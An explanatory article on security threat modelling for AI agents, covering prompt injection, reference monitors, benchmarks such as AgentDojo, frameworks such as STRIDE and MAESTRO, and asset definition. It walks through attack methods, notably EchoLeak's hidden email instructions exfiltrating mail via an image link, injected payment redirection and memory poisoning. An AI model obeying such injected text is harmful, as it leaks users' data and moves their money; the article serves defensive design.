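# Security Threat Modelling for AI Agents: Assets, Attacker Leverage, Trust Assumptions and Non-Goals

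## Threat models and AI agents: the background

A threat model is a written statement of what a system must protect, who may attack it and by what means, what its designers take on trust, and what they leave undefended. Engineers use it to choose defences, and reviewers use it to judge whether a security claim holds and against which attackers. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, a report for the United States Air Force, already made defining the threats the first step towards a secure system, before design begins. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, note that disagreements about how well a defence works are often disagreements about the threat model.

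AI agents need threat models of their own because a language model chooses their actions, and text written by strangers can influence the choice.

### The agent loop

An agent is a system in which a language model chooses and calls tools, step by step, to carry out a user's task. A tool is ordinary software, such as a function that reads a file, searches a mailbox or sends a payment. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, defines such systems by their loop. The system receives a goal from a person, breaks it into smaller tasks, acts through tools, observes the results, revises its plan and repeats until it reaches the goal or a stopping condition. People check on the system much less often than it acts.

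Suppose a user asks an agent to pay a bill saved as a file. The application first assembles a text, called the context, which holds the operator's standing instructions (the system prompt), descriptions of the available tools and the user's request. The planner, the part of the agent that decides which tools to call and with what arguments, is usually a language model. It reads the context and writes a request to open the file. The code around the model runs that call and appends the file's contents to the context. The planner reads the longer context, finds the payee and the amount, and writes a second request, to send the money. The code makes the payment and appends the confirmation, and the planner finishes with a message to the user.

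The planner in this sequence only emits text and never acts on the bank account directly. Other software turns the text into a consequential action, meaning a tool call with an effect outside the agent, such as a payment, a sent message or a deleted file. A designer can put a check between the text and the effect. The weakness is that the bill, which somebody else wrote, enters the same context as the user's request and influences every call that follows.

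### Prompt injection

Suppose the sender of the bill has added a line telling the assistant to transfer the whole balance to another account before paying. If the planner complies, the attacker has moved the user's money without having access to the agent. This is prompt injection, text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. It is indirect when the text arrives in content that the agent reads while working, as it does here. In direct injection, the attacker types the text to the model, as when a customer enters a message that overrides the rules a shop has given its chatbot. Indirect injection is the greater worry for agents because the victim has done nothing wrong and much of an agent's work is reading other people's text.

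In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C traces the weakness to how language models work. A model predicts the next token (a word or fragment of a word) from all the tokens before it, and nothing in that operation distinguishes instructions from data. Developers try to add the distinction by putting delimiters around outside content or training the model to prioritise the operator's and user's instructions. These measures make an injection less likely to work, but they do not create a boundary, because the delimiters are tokens in the same stream and the training only changes how likely the model is to respect them. Narisetty and colleagues cite measurements by Zverev and others in which neither prompting nor further training reliably produced a usable separation between instructions and data.

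Even a model that recognized instructions perfectly would face a further difficulty, because an agent ought to follow some of the instructions in outside content. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a checkout page that asks the visitor to log in first. An agent that ignored every such instruction would be safe from many injections but would fail at much ordinary work. Whether it should obey depends on where the instruction appears and who could have put it there, so the wording alone is often not enough to decide.

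### What contained the older injection attacks

Security engineers had seen this confusion of data with commands before, in buffer overflows. In a buffer overflow, a program copies input into a fixed region of memory without checking its length. Any excess goes into neighbouring memory and can overwrite values that determine what the program does next. Bounds checks prevent the overflow, and processors can block the execution of memory that holds data.

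SQL injection exploits programs that build database queries by pasting a visitor's input into SQL, the language the queries are written in. If a program looks up a customer by name and the visitor types `x' OR '1'='1`, the first quotation mark ends the name early and the rest becomes part of the query. The query's condition is now true of every row, so the database returns all the customers. Parameterized queries prevent this. The program sends the database a statement with a placeholder for the name, and supplies the name separately after the database has parsed the statement. The input can't change the structure of the query at that point, so the database only compares it with the stored names as a string of characters.

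Cross-site scripting does the same thing to a web page. A site displays a visitor's comment, and later visitors' browsers run a script hidden in it. Sites contain the attack by encoding the comment so that browsers display its symbols as text, and by declaring which script sources browsers may trust. Narisetty and colleagues point out that in all three cases, engineers got the problem under control by changing the structure through which data passes, after attempts to recognize malicious input had worked poorly.

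Natural language has no equivalent of the parameterized query. Because SQL has a formal grammar, which English lacks, a parser can determine what is code before any data arrives. A database can also compare a customer's name without understanding it, whereas an agent that pays a bill must interpret the bill, using the same mechanism that interprets the user's request. A designer can give the planner only a symbol that stands for the outside text, but then the planner cannot use the text's content to decide what to do next, which many tasks require it to do.

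David C considers the comparison with SQL injection dangerous because it leads developers to expect a patch that will close the hole. He thinks there is a good chance that no such patch will come, though this is a forecast about models rather than a proof. Narisetty and colleagues find the comparison useful for its history. Both views lead to much the same practical advice, which is that developers should assume an attacker will sometimes steer the planner and should use ordinary software to limit what the agent can then do.

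### Ideas from older computer security

Much of the vocabulary for doing this dates from the 1970s and 1980s. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) sorts security violations into unauthorized release of information, unauthorized modification of it and unauthorized denial of its use. The properties these violate are now called confidentiality, integrity and availability. An injected instruction breaches confidentiality if it makes the agent mail out a bank statement, integrity if it changes a stored payee, and availability if it makes the agent give up before paying the bill.

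Saltzer and Schroeder also named the principle of least privilege, under which every program and user should operate with only the privileges the job requires. An agent that summarizes mail does not need a tool for sending it. Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (*AgentDojo*, 2024) tested a simple version in which the model selects the tools it will need before it reads any outside content and can then use only those. This reduced the rate of successful attacks on GPT-4o, then one of the strongest models, to 7.5%. The method is limited because in 17% of their test cases, the tools required for the user's task were also enough to carry out the attack. For example, an agent cannot pay a bill without a tool that moves money, which an attacker could also use.

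So something has to examine the individual call. Anderson's report supplied the standard concept, the reference monitor, which checks every reference that a program makes to data, devices or other programs against a list of what the program's user may do. For an agent, it is a component outside the model that checks every tool call against a policy before the call takes effect. Anderson set three requirements:

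- Nobody can tamper with the mechanism.
- The system always invokes it, with no route around it.
- It is small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

The report assessed GCOS III, an operating system of the period, against this list. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but most of the operating system ran with that check suspended. The operating system could not itself serve as the mechanism, because it contained between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many for anyone to verify.

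Anderson concluded from the second requirement that any programs allowed to bypass the monitor belong to the security apparatus and must meet the same standards. Later writers call this apparatus the trusted computing base, meaning all the components that must work correctly for the security claim to hold. In an agent, it may include the monitor, the policy, the code that runs the tools and whatever records where a piece of data came from. If a language model writes the policy, the base includes the model too. Anderson also acknowledged the monitor concept's assumptions that the system had correctly identified its users, that guards and locks protected the machines, and that nobody could interfere with the communication lines.

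A monitor can check every request and still let an attack through if it checks for the wrong thing. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes the case that gave this failure its name. Tymshare, a company that sold computer time, kept a compiler in a system directory. The compiler recorded usage statistics in a file there, so the operators gave it permission to write in that directory. It also let users name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system checked that the compiler had permission to write there and allowed the write, and the company lost its billing records.

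No part had malfunctioned. The compiler acted with the authority of both the user who ran it and the operators who had licensed it, and it had no way to indicate whose authority it was using when it opened a file. Hardy proposed capabilities, which are tokens that both identify a file and confer the right to use it. The user would then have needed to give the compiler a capability for the billing file, which the user would not have had.

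An agent with a payment tool is in the compiler's position. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) examines the public code of three software packages for building agents: LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit. All three let a developer restrict which tools the agent can call. By default, none of them checks whether the specific values in a call are authorized, though developers can add such a check. In a demonstration with a mock payment system, LangChain's default path executed a call that redirected a merchant's payouts to an attacker's account. A gate written by Mellafe Zuvic refused the identical call because the account was not on the operator's list. David C goes further and calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies, which a designer cannot repair the way one could repair the compiler. If that is right,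 the gate, rather than the model, has to distinguish between the two authorities.

### AgentDojo and the attack success rate

Most published figures on these attacks come from benchmarks, and AgentDojo appears most often in the literature on agents. Debenedetti and colleagues built it to simulate four settings: an office workspace with mail, calendar and file storage, the messaging service Slack, a travel agency and a bank. It contains 97 user tasks, including the bill payment described above, and 27 injection tasks, each an attacker's goal. It pairs every user task with every injection task in the same setting. The workspace has 40 user tasks and 6 injection tasks, which makes 240 pairs; Slack adds 105, travel 140 and banking 144, for a total of 629 security cases. The benchmark has since grown, and *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) gives the number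 of combinations as over 900.

The attacker's text sits where an outsider could plausibly have written it, for instance in the body of an email. After each run, program code inspects the simulated environment to see whether, say, the money has left the account. Debenedetti and colleagues decided against using a language model as judge, since an injection good enough to fool the agent might fool the judge as well. They report three quantities:

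| Measure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| Benign utility | Share of user tasks that the agent completes with no attack present |
| Utility under attack | Share of security cases in which the agent completes the user's task without harmful side effects |
| Attack success rate | Share of security cases in which the attacker's goal comes about |

The attack success rate means little without the other two measures, because an agent that does nothing scores zero, the best possible result. In the 2024 tests, the more capable models were easier to attack, probably because weaker models fell for the attack but then failed to complete the attacker's task.

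The attack success rate is a sound measure for comparing two defences on the same model, tasks and attacks. It is much less reliable for broader comparisons, partly because it depends on the choice of tasks. Against GPT-4o in 2024, attacks in the Slack setting succeeded 92% of the time, while one travel task, which required the agent to book an expensive hotel and also send out personal data, never succeeded. The average therefore depends heavily on how many of each kind of task the benchmark contains. Li and colleagues add that only 6 of the 97 user tasks require the agent to change its plan in response to what it finds. A defence that holds the agent to its first plan therefore scores well on AgentDojo, even though it makes the agent less useful in ways the benchmark barely measures.

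An attack's success also depends on where it enters. Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, gave 13 models identical malicious text in either a tool's output or its description. Attacks on Gemini-3-Flash succeeded 8.8% of the time through the output and 74.6% through the description; for GPT-4.1 the figures were 54.9% and 6.8%. Of the 78 possible pairs of models, 35 changed order between the two routes, so a claim that one model is safer than another needs to specify the route of attack. However, testing tool outputs alone understated the worse of the two rates by a median of only 1.4 percentage points, and two models account for most of the average gap.

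The rate also describes a fixed number of attempts, usually one per case, using attacks the testers chose in advance. Attackers can try again and adapt to the defence. Narisetty and colleagues quote Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5 in coding environments, where attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt and 63.0% with a hundred.

Finally, papers use "attack success rate" to measure different events. AgentDojo counts an attack as successful when it achieves the attacker's goal in the simulated environment. Mellafe Zuvic counts a success when the model attempts an unauthorized call, even if the call is blocked, and warns that the result is not a breach rate. In his simulated payment service, two models attempted the fraudulent payout in ten out of ten trials, and the gate blocked every attempt. The attack success rate is 100% by his definition but would be zero by AgentDojo's.

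Even a zero on either count applies only to the attacks tested. Anderson made this point about the "tiger teams" that the military of his day hired to break into its computers. If a team failed, he argued, the security of the system was still unknown.

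## How threat models for AI agents are structured

Attack tests do not tell a team which attacks to prepare for, so the team has to work that out separately, preferably before it builds the agent. The Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?*, the work of fifteen practitioners, reduces the job to four questions. A team building the bill-paying agent might answer them like this:

- *What are we working on?* A planner, a tool that reads files, a tool that sends payments and a log, together with the people and services outside them.
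- *What can go wrong?* A stranger's text in a bill may redirect a payment.
- *What are we going to do about it?* Restrict the payees, and accept the remaining risk for small sums.
- *Did we do a good enough job?* The restriction exists in the code, and the drawing of the agent still matches the agent.

Shostack (2024), in *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling*, explains the wording of the four questions, which developed between 2006 and 2014. He prefers "working on" to "building" because it keeps a team focused on the part it can still change easily. "Do about it" includes accepting or transferring a risk, as well as reducing or removing it.

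A threat model that covers only one part of an agent can miss attacks that combine several parts. For example, one team may add a tool that reads mail and another a tool that sends payments, and an attacker can use the first to reach the second. Shostack writes that ideally the teams would collaborate and discover the threats to the whole system.

### STRIDE

Without a checklist, a team asked what can go wrong tends to list the attacks it remembers. STRIDE is a checklist of six kinds of threat, whose initials form its name. Each kind violates one security property. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg created STRIDE in 1999, and Microsoft later popularised it.

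| Threat | Property violated | Example with the bill-paying agent |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Authentication | A fraudster sends a bill in the name of a regular supplier |
| Tampering | Integrity | Someone edits the bill in a shared folder after the user has checked it |
| Repudiation | Non-repudiation | The log shows only that the agent paid, so nobody can prove who ordered the payment |
| Information disclosure | Confidentiality | The agent quotes the user's bank balance in a reply to the supplier |
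| Denial of service | Availability | Text in the bill makes the agent reread the file until it runs out of permitted steps |
| Elevation of privilege | Authorization | A sender with no access to the account gets the agent to move money from it |

*Threat Modeling*, a 2006 article by Hernan, Lambert and colleagues, engineers who used the method at Microsoft, describes the procedure. The team draws a diagram of the system's processes, data stores, data flows and "interactors", which are the people and services outside the system. It marks trust boundaries where data or requests need checking because the two sides are trusted differently. It then checks each element for the threats that apply to it. All six threats apply to processes. Tampering, disclosure and denial of service apply to stores and flows, while spoofing and repudiation apply to interactors. An agent with two processes, one store,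 four flows and two interactors therefore needs 12 + 3 + 12 + 4 = 31 checks. The team finds a defence for each threat and repeats the exercise until it is comfortable with the remaining threats.

The diagram matters as much as the checklist, because nobody checks an element that is missing from the diagram. Hernan and colleagues give rules for catching omissions, such as checking that every data store has both a writer and a reader.

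### What the agent-specific schemes add

Huang (2025), in *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework*, objects that STRIDE has too little to offer on attacks against machine-learning models, on poisoned data, or on agents that interact with one another. His own scheme, MAESTRO, which the Cloud Security Alliance published, divides an agent system into seven layers:

1. The foundation model.
2. Data operations, such as databases, document stores and the software that searches them.
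3. The agent framework, which runs the loop.
4. The infrastructure on which everything is deployed.
5. Evaluation and observability, meaning tests, logs and monitoring.
6. Security and compliance, which cuts across the other layers.
7. The ecosystem of users, applications and other agents.

Huang lists typical threats for each layer and then has the analyst look for attacks that cross layers. In his example, an attacker exploits an infrastructure flaw to get into a running agent, then plants false data in the agent's data store, which corrupts the model's next update.

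His criticism of STRIDE is fairer about its guidance than about its categories. Someone who plants false entries in an agent's memory has tampered with a data store, and the 2006 chart already lists tampering as a threat to every data store. But a reviewer using the chart still has to know that agents keep memories and that a false entry can steer a later session. MAESTRO's lists include this information. They also include failures that need no attacker, such as an agent's goals drifting from its intended purpose. STRIDE does not cover these failures because it is concerned with intruders.

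OWASP, a non-profit organisation best known for its lists of web vulnerabilities, keeps two lists of threats to agents. The longer one is part of a guide that also contains a reference architecture, mitigations and example threat models. MAESTRO's *Threat Taxonomy* adopts fifteen threats from that list, beginning with memory poisoning, and adds thirty-two more, sorted by layer. The shorter list is the Top 10 for Agentic Applications, which OWASP (2025) released in December in response to actual incidents. Six of its entries concern what an attacker can do to or through a single agent: hijack its goal, misuse its tools, abuse its identity and privileges, get it to execute code, poison its memory, or compromise a component it depends on. The other four are insecure messages between agents, failures that cascade from one agent to the next, exploitation of people's trust in agents, and rogue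 agents.

These entries overlap, since attackers often get an agent to misuse a tool by hijacking its goal. In *Every Component Passed Review*, a talk by the security architect Christian Schneider, a single attack on a customer-service system is given six of the ten labels. The number of labels in a threat model is therefore a poor guide to how many attacks it describes.

MITRE ATLAS catalogues the tactics and techniques that attackers use against AI systems. A tactic is what the attacker wants at some stage of the attack, and a technique is a way of getting it. Infosecurity Magazine matches these schemes to the four questions. It suggests MAESTRO for describing what a team is working on, and ATLAS and the OWASP lists for identifying what can go wrong. For the last question, it proposes the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the United States standards agency, which divides an institution's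 work on risk into governing, mapping, measuring and managing. The framework also covers fairness and explainability. It is for running a risk programme, so a team that adopts it still has to write the threat model for its agent.

*Threat modeling agentic AI* (Schneider, 2026) describes a table that OWASP published in May 2026, which links each Top 10 risk to requirements in AIUC-1, a standard that outside auditors use to certify agents. The table links goal hijacking, for example, to six main requirements, including one to prevent unauthorized agent actions. OWASP cautions that a link shows relevance, "not sufficiency", so a team could meet all six requirements and still be vulnerable to a particular hijacking attack. OWASP also identified eight gaps where the standard lacked a suitable requirement.

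The schemes also give conflicting advice on which threats to deal with first. In the ten-phase MAESTRO process, a longer procedure based on the same seven layers, analysts multiply a threat's severity by its likelihood and by how much of the defence is still missing, then divide by the cost of the remedy. Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* warns against multiplying impact by likelihood, because something that happens once in a million interactions may happen thousands of times a day in a product used worldwide. It recommends setting priority by impact alone and using likelihood only to choose the kind of response.

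Microsoft's reason is scale, but likelihood is awkward to apply to attacks at any scale. Hernan and colleagues point out that an attacker who arranges the right conditions will trigger a flaw that had only a one-in-a-billion chance of appearing by accident. A low likelihood estimate therefore seems a poor reason to give a severe threat lower priority.

### The form that research papers use

Papers that propose or attack a defence use a more compact form. The names and order of its fields vary, but a full version has seven fields.

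| Field | Entry for the bill-paying agent |
|---|---|
| System | One planner, a file reader and a payment tool, working for one user |
| Assets | The money in the account and the user's bank records |
| Attacker's goal | Move money to an account that the attacker controls |
| Attacker's access and knowledge | Can write the text of bills but cannot touch the user's computer; knows the defence and can send a hundred bills |
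| Defender's powers | Can check or block any tool call; cannot retrain the model |
| Security goal | No payment goes to an account outside the user's list, whatever the planner writes |
| Exclusions | Inflated bills from payees on the list; a compromised bank |

The practitioner frameworks fill some of these fields thoroughly. A STRIDE diagram or a map of MAESTRO's layers describes the system. Microsoft tells teams to start with assets, and the ten-phase MAESTRO process has analysts trace where each asset is created, stored, sent and destroyed. The MAESTRO process also includes profiles of five kinds of attacker, from criminals outside the organisation to already subverted agents, and has the team record what it left out of scope and which risks it accepted. STRIDE's categories and the OWASP Top 10 have no such fields. Hernan and colleagues tell the reader to think like all attackers at once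 rather than profile them separately.

The frameworks are weakest at specifying exactly what the attacker can do and knows. A MAESTRO profile covers skill, resources, motivation, likely routes of attack and the ability to sustain a campaign. It omits how many attempts the attacker gets and whether the attacker has studied the particular defence. Those details can determine whether an attack succeeds, as Anthropic's figures for repeated attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 showed. MAESTRO's top effectiveness rating for a filter could be accurate for the first attempt but not for the hundredth. Schneider's procedure partly compensates by having the team assume, for each control, that the attacker knows about it and adapts.

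They also lack a security goal in the research sense, meaning a statement that a single successful attack would prove false. Microsoft's advice to decide early which actions a system should never take comes closest. The MAESTRO process classifies each threat as mitigated, accepted, transferred or deferred, where "mitigated" means that controls have reduced the risk to an acceptable level. Two careful reviewers could disagree about whether a threat is mitigated, and no experiment would settle it. The goal in the table is easier to test because one payment to an unlisted account would refute it.

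The frameworks mostly present the defender's powers as lists of controls, without stating what the defender cannot change. The MAESTRO process addresses one such limit. It requires a team that buys an agent and cannot see its source code to count the defences as planned only, unless the vendor's attestations or an outside audit provide evidence that they exist.

Organisations need to know who is responsible for the remaining risk and when to review it, but the research form does not record either. The MAESTRO process, by contrast, requires a named owner for every accepted or deferred risk and a monthly review of critical ones. A company could sensibly use a framework to search for threats, then write a research-style statement for each defence it relies on heavily.

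### EchoLeak, by component and by path

A common objection to STRIDE, and to any method that examines parts one at a time, is that an attack on an agent may consist entirely of permitted steps. The usual example is EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, Microsoft's assistant for mail and documents. Researchers at the security group Aim Labs found it, and it became public in June 2025 with a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. In Schneider's account the attack went as follows:

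1. The attacker sent the victim an email containing instructions in invisible text. The victim did not need to open it.
2. Days later, the victim asked Copilot to summarise recent emails.
3. Copilot's retrieval system, which searches for relevant documents and adds them to the context, brought in the attacker's email.
4. The model followed the hidden instructions and wrote a link to an image, with the contents of a sensitive email packed into the link's address.
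5. The victim's browser tried to load the image, and the request carried the contents out.

Microsoft has since fixed the flaw on its own servers.

Schneider imagines a component-by-component STRIDE review of such an assistant in which every component passes but the attack still works. The mail intake passes because access to the mailbox is authenticated and limited. Retrieval passes because the system parses and filters what it finds. The model passes because only authorised people can reach it and its system prompt, and the tool connectors pass because they check permissions against an explicit list.

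The same six categories give a different result when the reviewer follows the email through the system. Once retrieval adds the email to the context, a stranger has altered the planner's input, which is tampering. When the planner follows the email's instructions, someone with no right to read the mailbox controls what happens to its contents, which is elevation of privilege. The image request is information disclosure. Schneider also concludes that EchoLeak looks compliant when reviewers examine each component separately, but not when they examine the path, and he recommends keeping STRIDE and adding path analysis to it.

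His example is somewhat unfair to the older method. He made up the review with the four ticks for illustration, and its list of components leaves out the browser, which is where the data escaped. Hernan and colleagues would have wanted the browser on the diagram. Its request to an outside server would then have appeared as a data flow, which needs a disclosure check under their chart. The planner is a process, so it also needs a check for elevation of privilege. Asking who can reach the system prompt is too narrow a version of that check when strangers' emails reach the same context.

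Even a complete diagram would not have been enough, because the browser's request on its own looks like an ordinary attempt to load an image. The request is harmful because its address contains private mail and a stranger caused the mail to be put there. A reviewer can learn both facts only from earlier steps. In 2006, Hernan and colleagues acknowledged that they could not show that components which are each immune to a threat stay immune when combined, and they observed that threats often appear only when people join systems together. Yet they advised readers not to get too caught up in tracing a threat's follow-up consequences. That advice was reasonable for a sales database, but it does not suit an agent, where the follow-up consequences include most of the attack.

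Analysts can examine larger parts of a system while keeping the same threat categories. *Interaction-based Privacy Threat Elicitation*, by Sion, Wuyts and colleagues, distinguishes searching for threats in each element from searching in each interaction between elements, and STRIDE has a variant for each. An interaction still covers only two components, though, and EchoLeak passed through at least four. A reviewer working pair by pair would need to track, from one pair to the next, whether the data includes anything private and whether an outsider could have influenced it.

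The software developer Simon Willison's "lethal trifecta" test uses much the same notes to check whether a whole session combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. Copilot's session had all three, and removing any one would have stopped EchoLeak. The test takes minutes, but it covers only disclosure. A bill can redirect a payment without revealing anything private, so an agent could pass the test and still lose the user's money.

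Schneider draws attack trees for the more dangerous paths. The attacker's goal is at the top, and the branches below it are either alternatives or conditions that must all hold. EchoLeak works only if retrieval selects the email, the planner follows its instructions, the answer can contain an image link, and the browser loads the image. Blocking any one of these stops the attack, so the tree shows the team where one control would be enough.

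A team can also attach numbers to the branches. In Schneider's illustrative example, a classifier blocks about 85% of injections and a second guardrail blocks about 70%. If the two fail independently, 0.15 × 0.30, or 4.5%, of attempts get past both. Independence is doubtful, because an attacker who knows about both controls will look for wording that fools both. In the worst case, everything that passes the stronger control also passes the weaker one, and 15% of attempts get through.

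Following every path is impossible in practice. An agent with five tools that takes six steps can call them in 5⁶, or 15,625, different sequences, even before considering what the calls contain. Shostack raises a related concern about security practitioners who worry about threats that only the whole system reveals. He writes that they examine ever larger views of the system, and the people doing the work can act on a smaller share of the findings. It helps to work backwards from the few consequential actions and every channel through which data can leave, asking what text could have influenced each. For Copilot, that search would have started at the image request and reached the stranger's email in a few steps.

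### Whether one scheme finds more than another

No published study seems to have had separate teams apply STRIDE, MAESTRO and the OWASP lists to the same agent and compared their findings. Researchers have compared how many threats per-element and per-interaction analysis produce for conventional software, and how quickly, but those systems had no planner that outside text could steer. Advocates of the newer schemes rely on worked examples like EchoLeak, which they chose after the attack was known.

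A fair trial would give each team the same documentation and the same number of hours, then score the results against working attacks the teams had not seen. It would also have to count false alarms, since a list of forty-seven threats will produce more findings than a list of six, whether or not the findings are real. Hernan and colleagues wrote in 2006 that the field had no well-established way to measure the quality of a threat model, and for agents that still appears to be true. Shostack, who co-wrote the 2006 article, is keeping STRIDE and adding to it. His *Supplemental materials for Threat Modeling* gives a contents list for the second edition of his textbook, with one chapter on STRIDE and a separate one on threats to language models.

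## Assets: what an attack can damage

A team cannot search for threats until it has decided what would count as damage. An asset is something whose loss, disclosure, corruption or unavailability would harm the user or the operator, regardless of how an attacker might reach it. For example, the money in a user's account is an asset whether a thief uses a forged bill, a stolen password or a dishonest bank clerk to take it, and it remains an asset when someone invents a new method.

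One way to apply the definition is to suppose that something has leaked, changed or stopped working, and that nothing else has happened. It is an asset if someone is already worse off. If the harm depends on another step, the asset is probably whatever that step would damage.

### The main kinds of asset

For most agents, the most important asset is the integrity of consequential actions. An agent can do harm by failing to act as well as by acting. *ConfGuard* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) protects an agent that reads sensor data from industrial machines and orders maintenance. An attacker could suppress a needed repair or trigger an unnecessary one, so the paper defines its asset as the integrity of the maintenance decision in both directions. It prices a missed failure at $50,000 and an unnecessary repair at $200.

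*Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (2026) explains why integrity matters so much here by comparing prompt injection with attacks on speculative execution. In speculative execution, a processor starts work early and rolls it back if the guess was wrong, but a payment that an agent makes because of an injected prompt is not rolled back.

Confidentiality covers all the data the agent can reach, which is usually far more than the task needs. An agent that opens a mailbox to find one bill puts the whole mailbox at risk. Sending a statement to the accountant the user named is not a loss, since the task intends it. Credentials, such as passwords and access tokens, need a separate entry because a thief can use them without the agent, bypassing any check on the agent's calls. Persistent memory, the notes an agent keeps between sessions, is an asset to the extent that the user relies on those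 notes being available and correct.

Budgets are easier to overlook. *Bounded Autonomy* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) studied attacks that raise costs by making an agent use more tokens. Oversized tool outputs raised one agent's consumption from 179,400 tokens to 912,800. The extra cost is a harm even if the agent finishes the user's task, so a test that only checked whether the task was complete would miss the attack.

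Audit records let an operator find out what happened and put it right. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) describes a runtime, a layer of software between an agent and the machine, in which records can explain a decision but never authorize one. If a system accepted a log entry as proof of approval, attackers would have a reason to forge log entries.

An attack can also damage the decisions users make based on what an agent writes. Suppose a supplier plants text on its website that leads an agent to recommend that supplier, and the user then signs a contract. The user has been harmed even though the agent made no unauthorized call. Microsoft warns that teams often under-protect abstract assets like trust and correctness, and that users accept wrong outputs when a system's design makes errors hard to spot. Some security designs explicitly leave misleading text out of scope.

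### Two published lists

Microsoft's list dates from February 2026 and Zhang's from June. They overlap less than one might expect.

| Kind of asset | Microsoft | Zhang |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | Integrity of agent actions and their downstream effects | Files, code repositories, shell commands, and the remote systems the agent reaches |
| Data | Privacy and security of user and business data | Data labelled by sensitivity and origin |
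| Credentials | Mentioned only as an obvious case | Credentials and configuration for outside services |
| Memory and context | Integrity of instructions, prompts and contextual data | Stored memory and prompt context |
| Budgets | Not listed | Model calls and finite resource budgets |
| Records | Not listed as an asset, though the same article recommends audit trails | Records needed to explain or recover operations |
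| The user | Safety, and trust in the system's outputs | Interactions with people, such as approvals |

The lists differ mostly because they serve different purposes. Zhang lists things a runtime can guard, so each item corresponds to a request the software can check. The list leaves out the harm of a user believing a wrong answer, because no check on a tool call would prevent it. Microsoft addresses product teams and starts closer to the people who may be harmed. Its entries are harder to test, since it is unclear what observation would show that "user trust" had been lost. *Agentao* (2026), which describes another runtime, has a list much like Zhang's, with files, secrets, memory, external services, tool outputs and audit logs, but it leaves out budgets.

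A team could reasonably use Microsoft's list to find the harms, then work out which concrete objects each harm involves. For the bill-paying agent, "integrity of agent actions" involves the account balance and the list of permitted payees.

Both lists also include items that cause harm only through their consequences. A shell command can delete files, and an altered prompt can change what the agent does next.

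### Assets and the means of reaching them

A means is something an attacker uses to reach an asset. An object can be both, and threat modellers should state which role they are considering, because the two roles need different defences.

Changing the system prompt does no damage until the agent acts differently, so where integrity is concerned, the prompt is a means of attack rather than an asset. Its confidentiality can still need protection, and *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) includes system prompts among the things to keep confidential. A leak harms the operator immediately if the prompt contains a trade secret, but does very little harm if it contains only generic instructions about tone.

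*The plan.* *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) assumes that an attacker may control the agent's entire set of goals. In its example, an agent is repairing a failed software deployment, and the task individually permits three steps: selecting an unreviewed version, recording a review, and directing live traffic to the selected version. A corrupted plan skips the review, so unreviewed code would serve real users. The asset is the live service, which the altered plan doesn't damage until the last step. A plan can also be an asset itself, for example if it reveals which company a client intends to buy.

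*When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) lists four goals that an attacker can pursue by getting an agent to store a malicious memory entry: wrong outputs or actions in later sessions, disclosure of private information, covert reports on the user's activities, and actions beyond the agent's intended scope. In all four, the entry is a means to the goal. A memory entry is also an asset if someone will rely on what it records, such as the user's allergies.

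*Chaining Skills to Hijack LLM Agents* (2026) applies the distinction consistently. In its attacks, one set of reusable instructions has the agent write a record, and another has the agent read it later. The paper classifies each attack by what the victim loses, and does not count the record itself as a loss. The victim loses confidentiality when a file leaves the task's scope, integrity when the agent deletes or overwrites a file, and availability when the agent repeats work.

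An access token is worth listing as an asset, even though it is strictly a means to an end and does nothing until someone uses it. Once it has leaked, an attacker can use it outside the agent, where the designer's controls no longer apply. Its importance depends on what it gives access to and how quickly the operator can revoke it. A permanent key to a payment account needs more protection than a token that can read one calendar for five minutes.

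### What happens when the prompt is the only asset

Suppose the team behind the bill-paying agent lists "the integrity of the prompt" as its asset, with the security goal that no outside text may alter the system prompt or pass as an instruction from the user. An attacker then sends a forged bill that contains no instructions, only a plausible amount and the attacker's account number. The agent pays it, and the user loses the money even though the team has met its security goal. If the team had listed the payment as the asset, it would have had to ask which accounts may receive money, and an obvious answer would have been to restrict payees. The prompt-integrity goal is also too broad, because an injection that only makes the agent reply in rhyme violates it as much as one that steals money.

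In a similar study, Arunkumar and colleagues tested two kinds of attack. One plants text in the manuals that the agent consults. The other slightly alters the sensor readings that a separate program uses to estimate how many operating cycles a machine has left. When the only defence was a defensive prompt, the sensor attacks, which inject no text, produced a harmful decision in 54% of the cases where one was possible. Adding a monitor that tracked where data came from did not change this rate, because the false estimate came from a legitimate source. ConfGuard, which checks whether estimates and decisions are consistent with how machines wear out, reduced it to 12%. These tests used simulated engines and a fairly small planner, Qwen3-14B, so the exact rates may not carry over to other systems.

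Checking an output is not enough if it is the wrong output. In one of the paper's examples, a planted service bulletin persuades the agent to order immediate maintenance, while the agent truthfully reports that the machine has about 70 cycles left. A monitor that compared this number with the range implied by the sensors, 42.1 to 97.9 cycles, would let the order through. ConfGuard applies a fixed rule to the range:

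- If the whole range is below 25 cycles, the machine needs maintenance now.
- If the whole range is above 60 cycles, it needs no action.
- Otherwise, it needs an inspection.

The rule gives "inspection" here, so ConfGuard rejects the order. All 300 attempts to change a decision's urgency through planted text failed. Arunkumar and colleagues note that this result follows from their definitions, since they count an attack as successful only when the decision departs from the rule.

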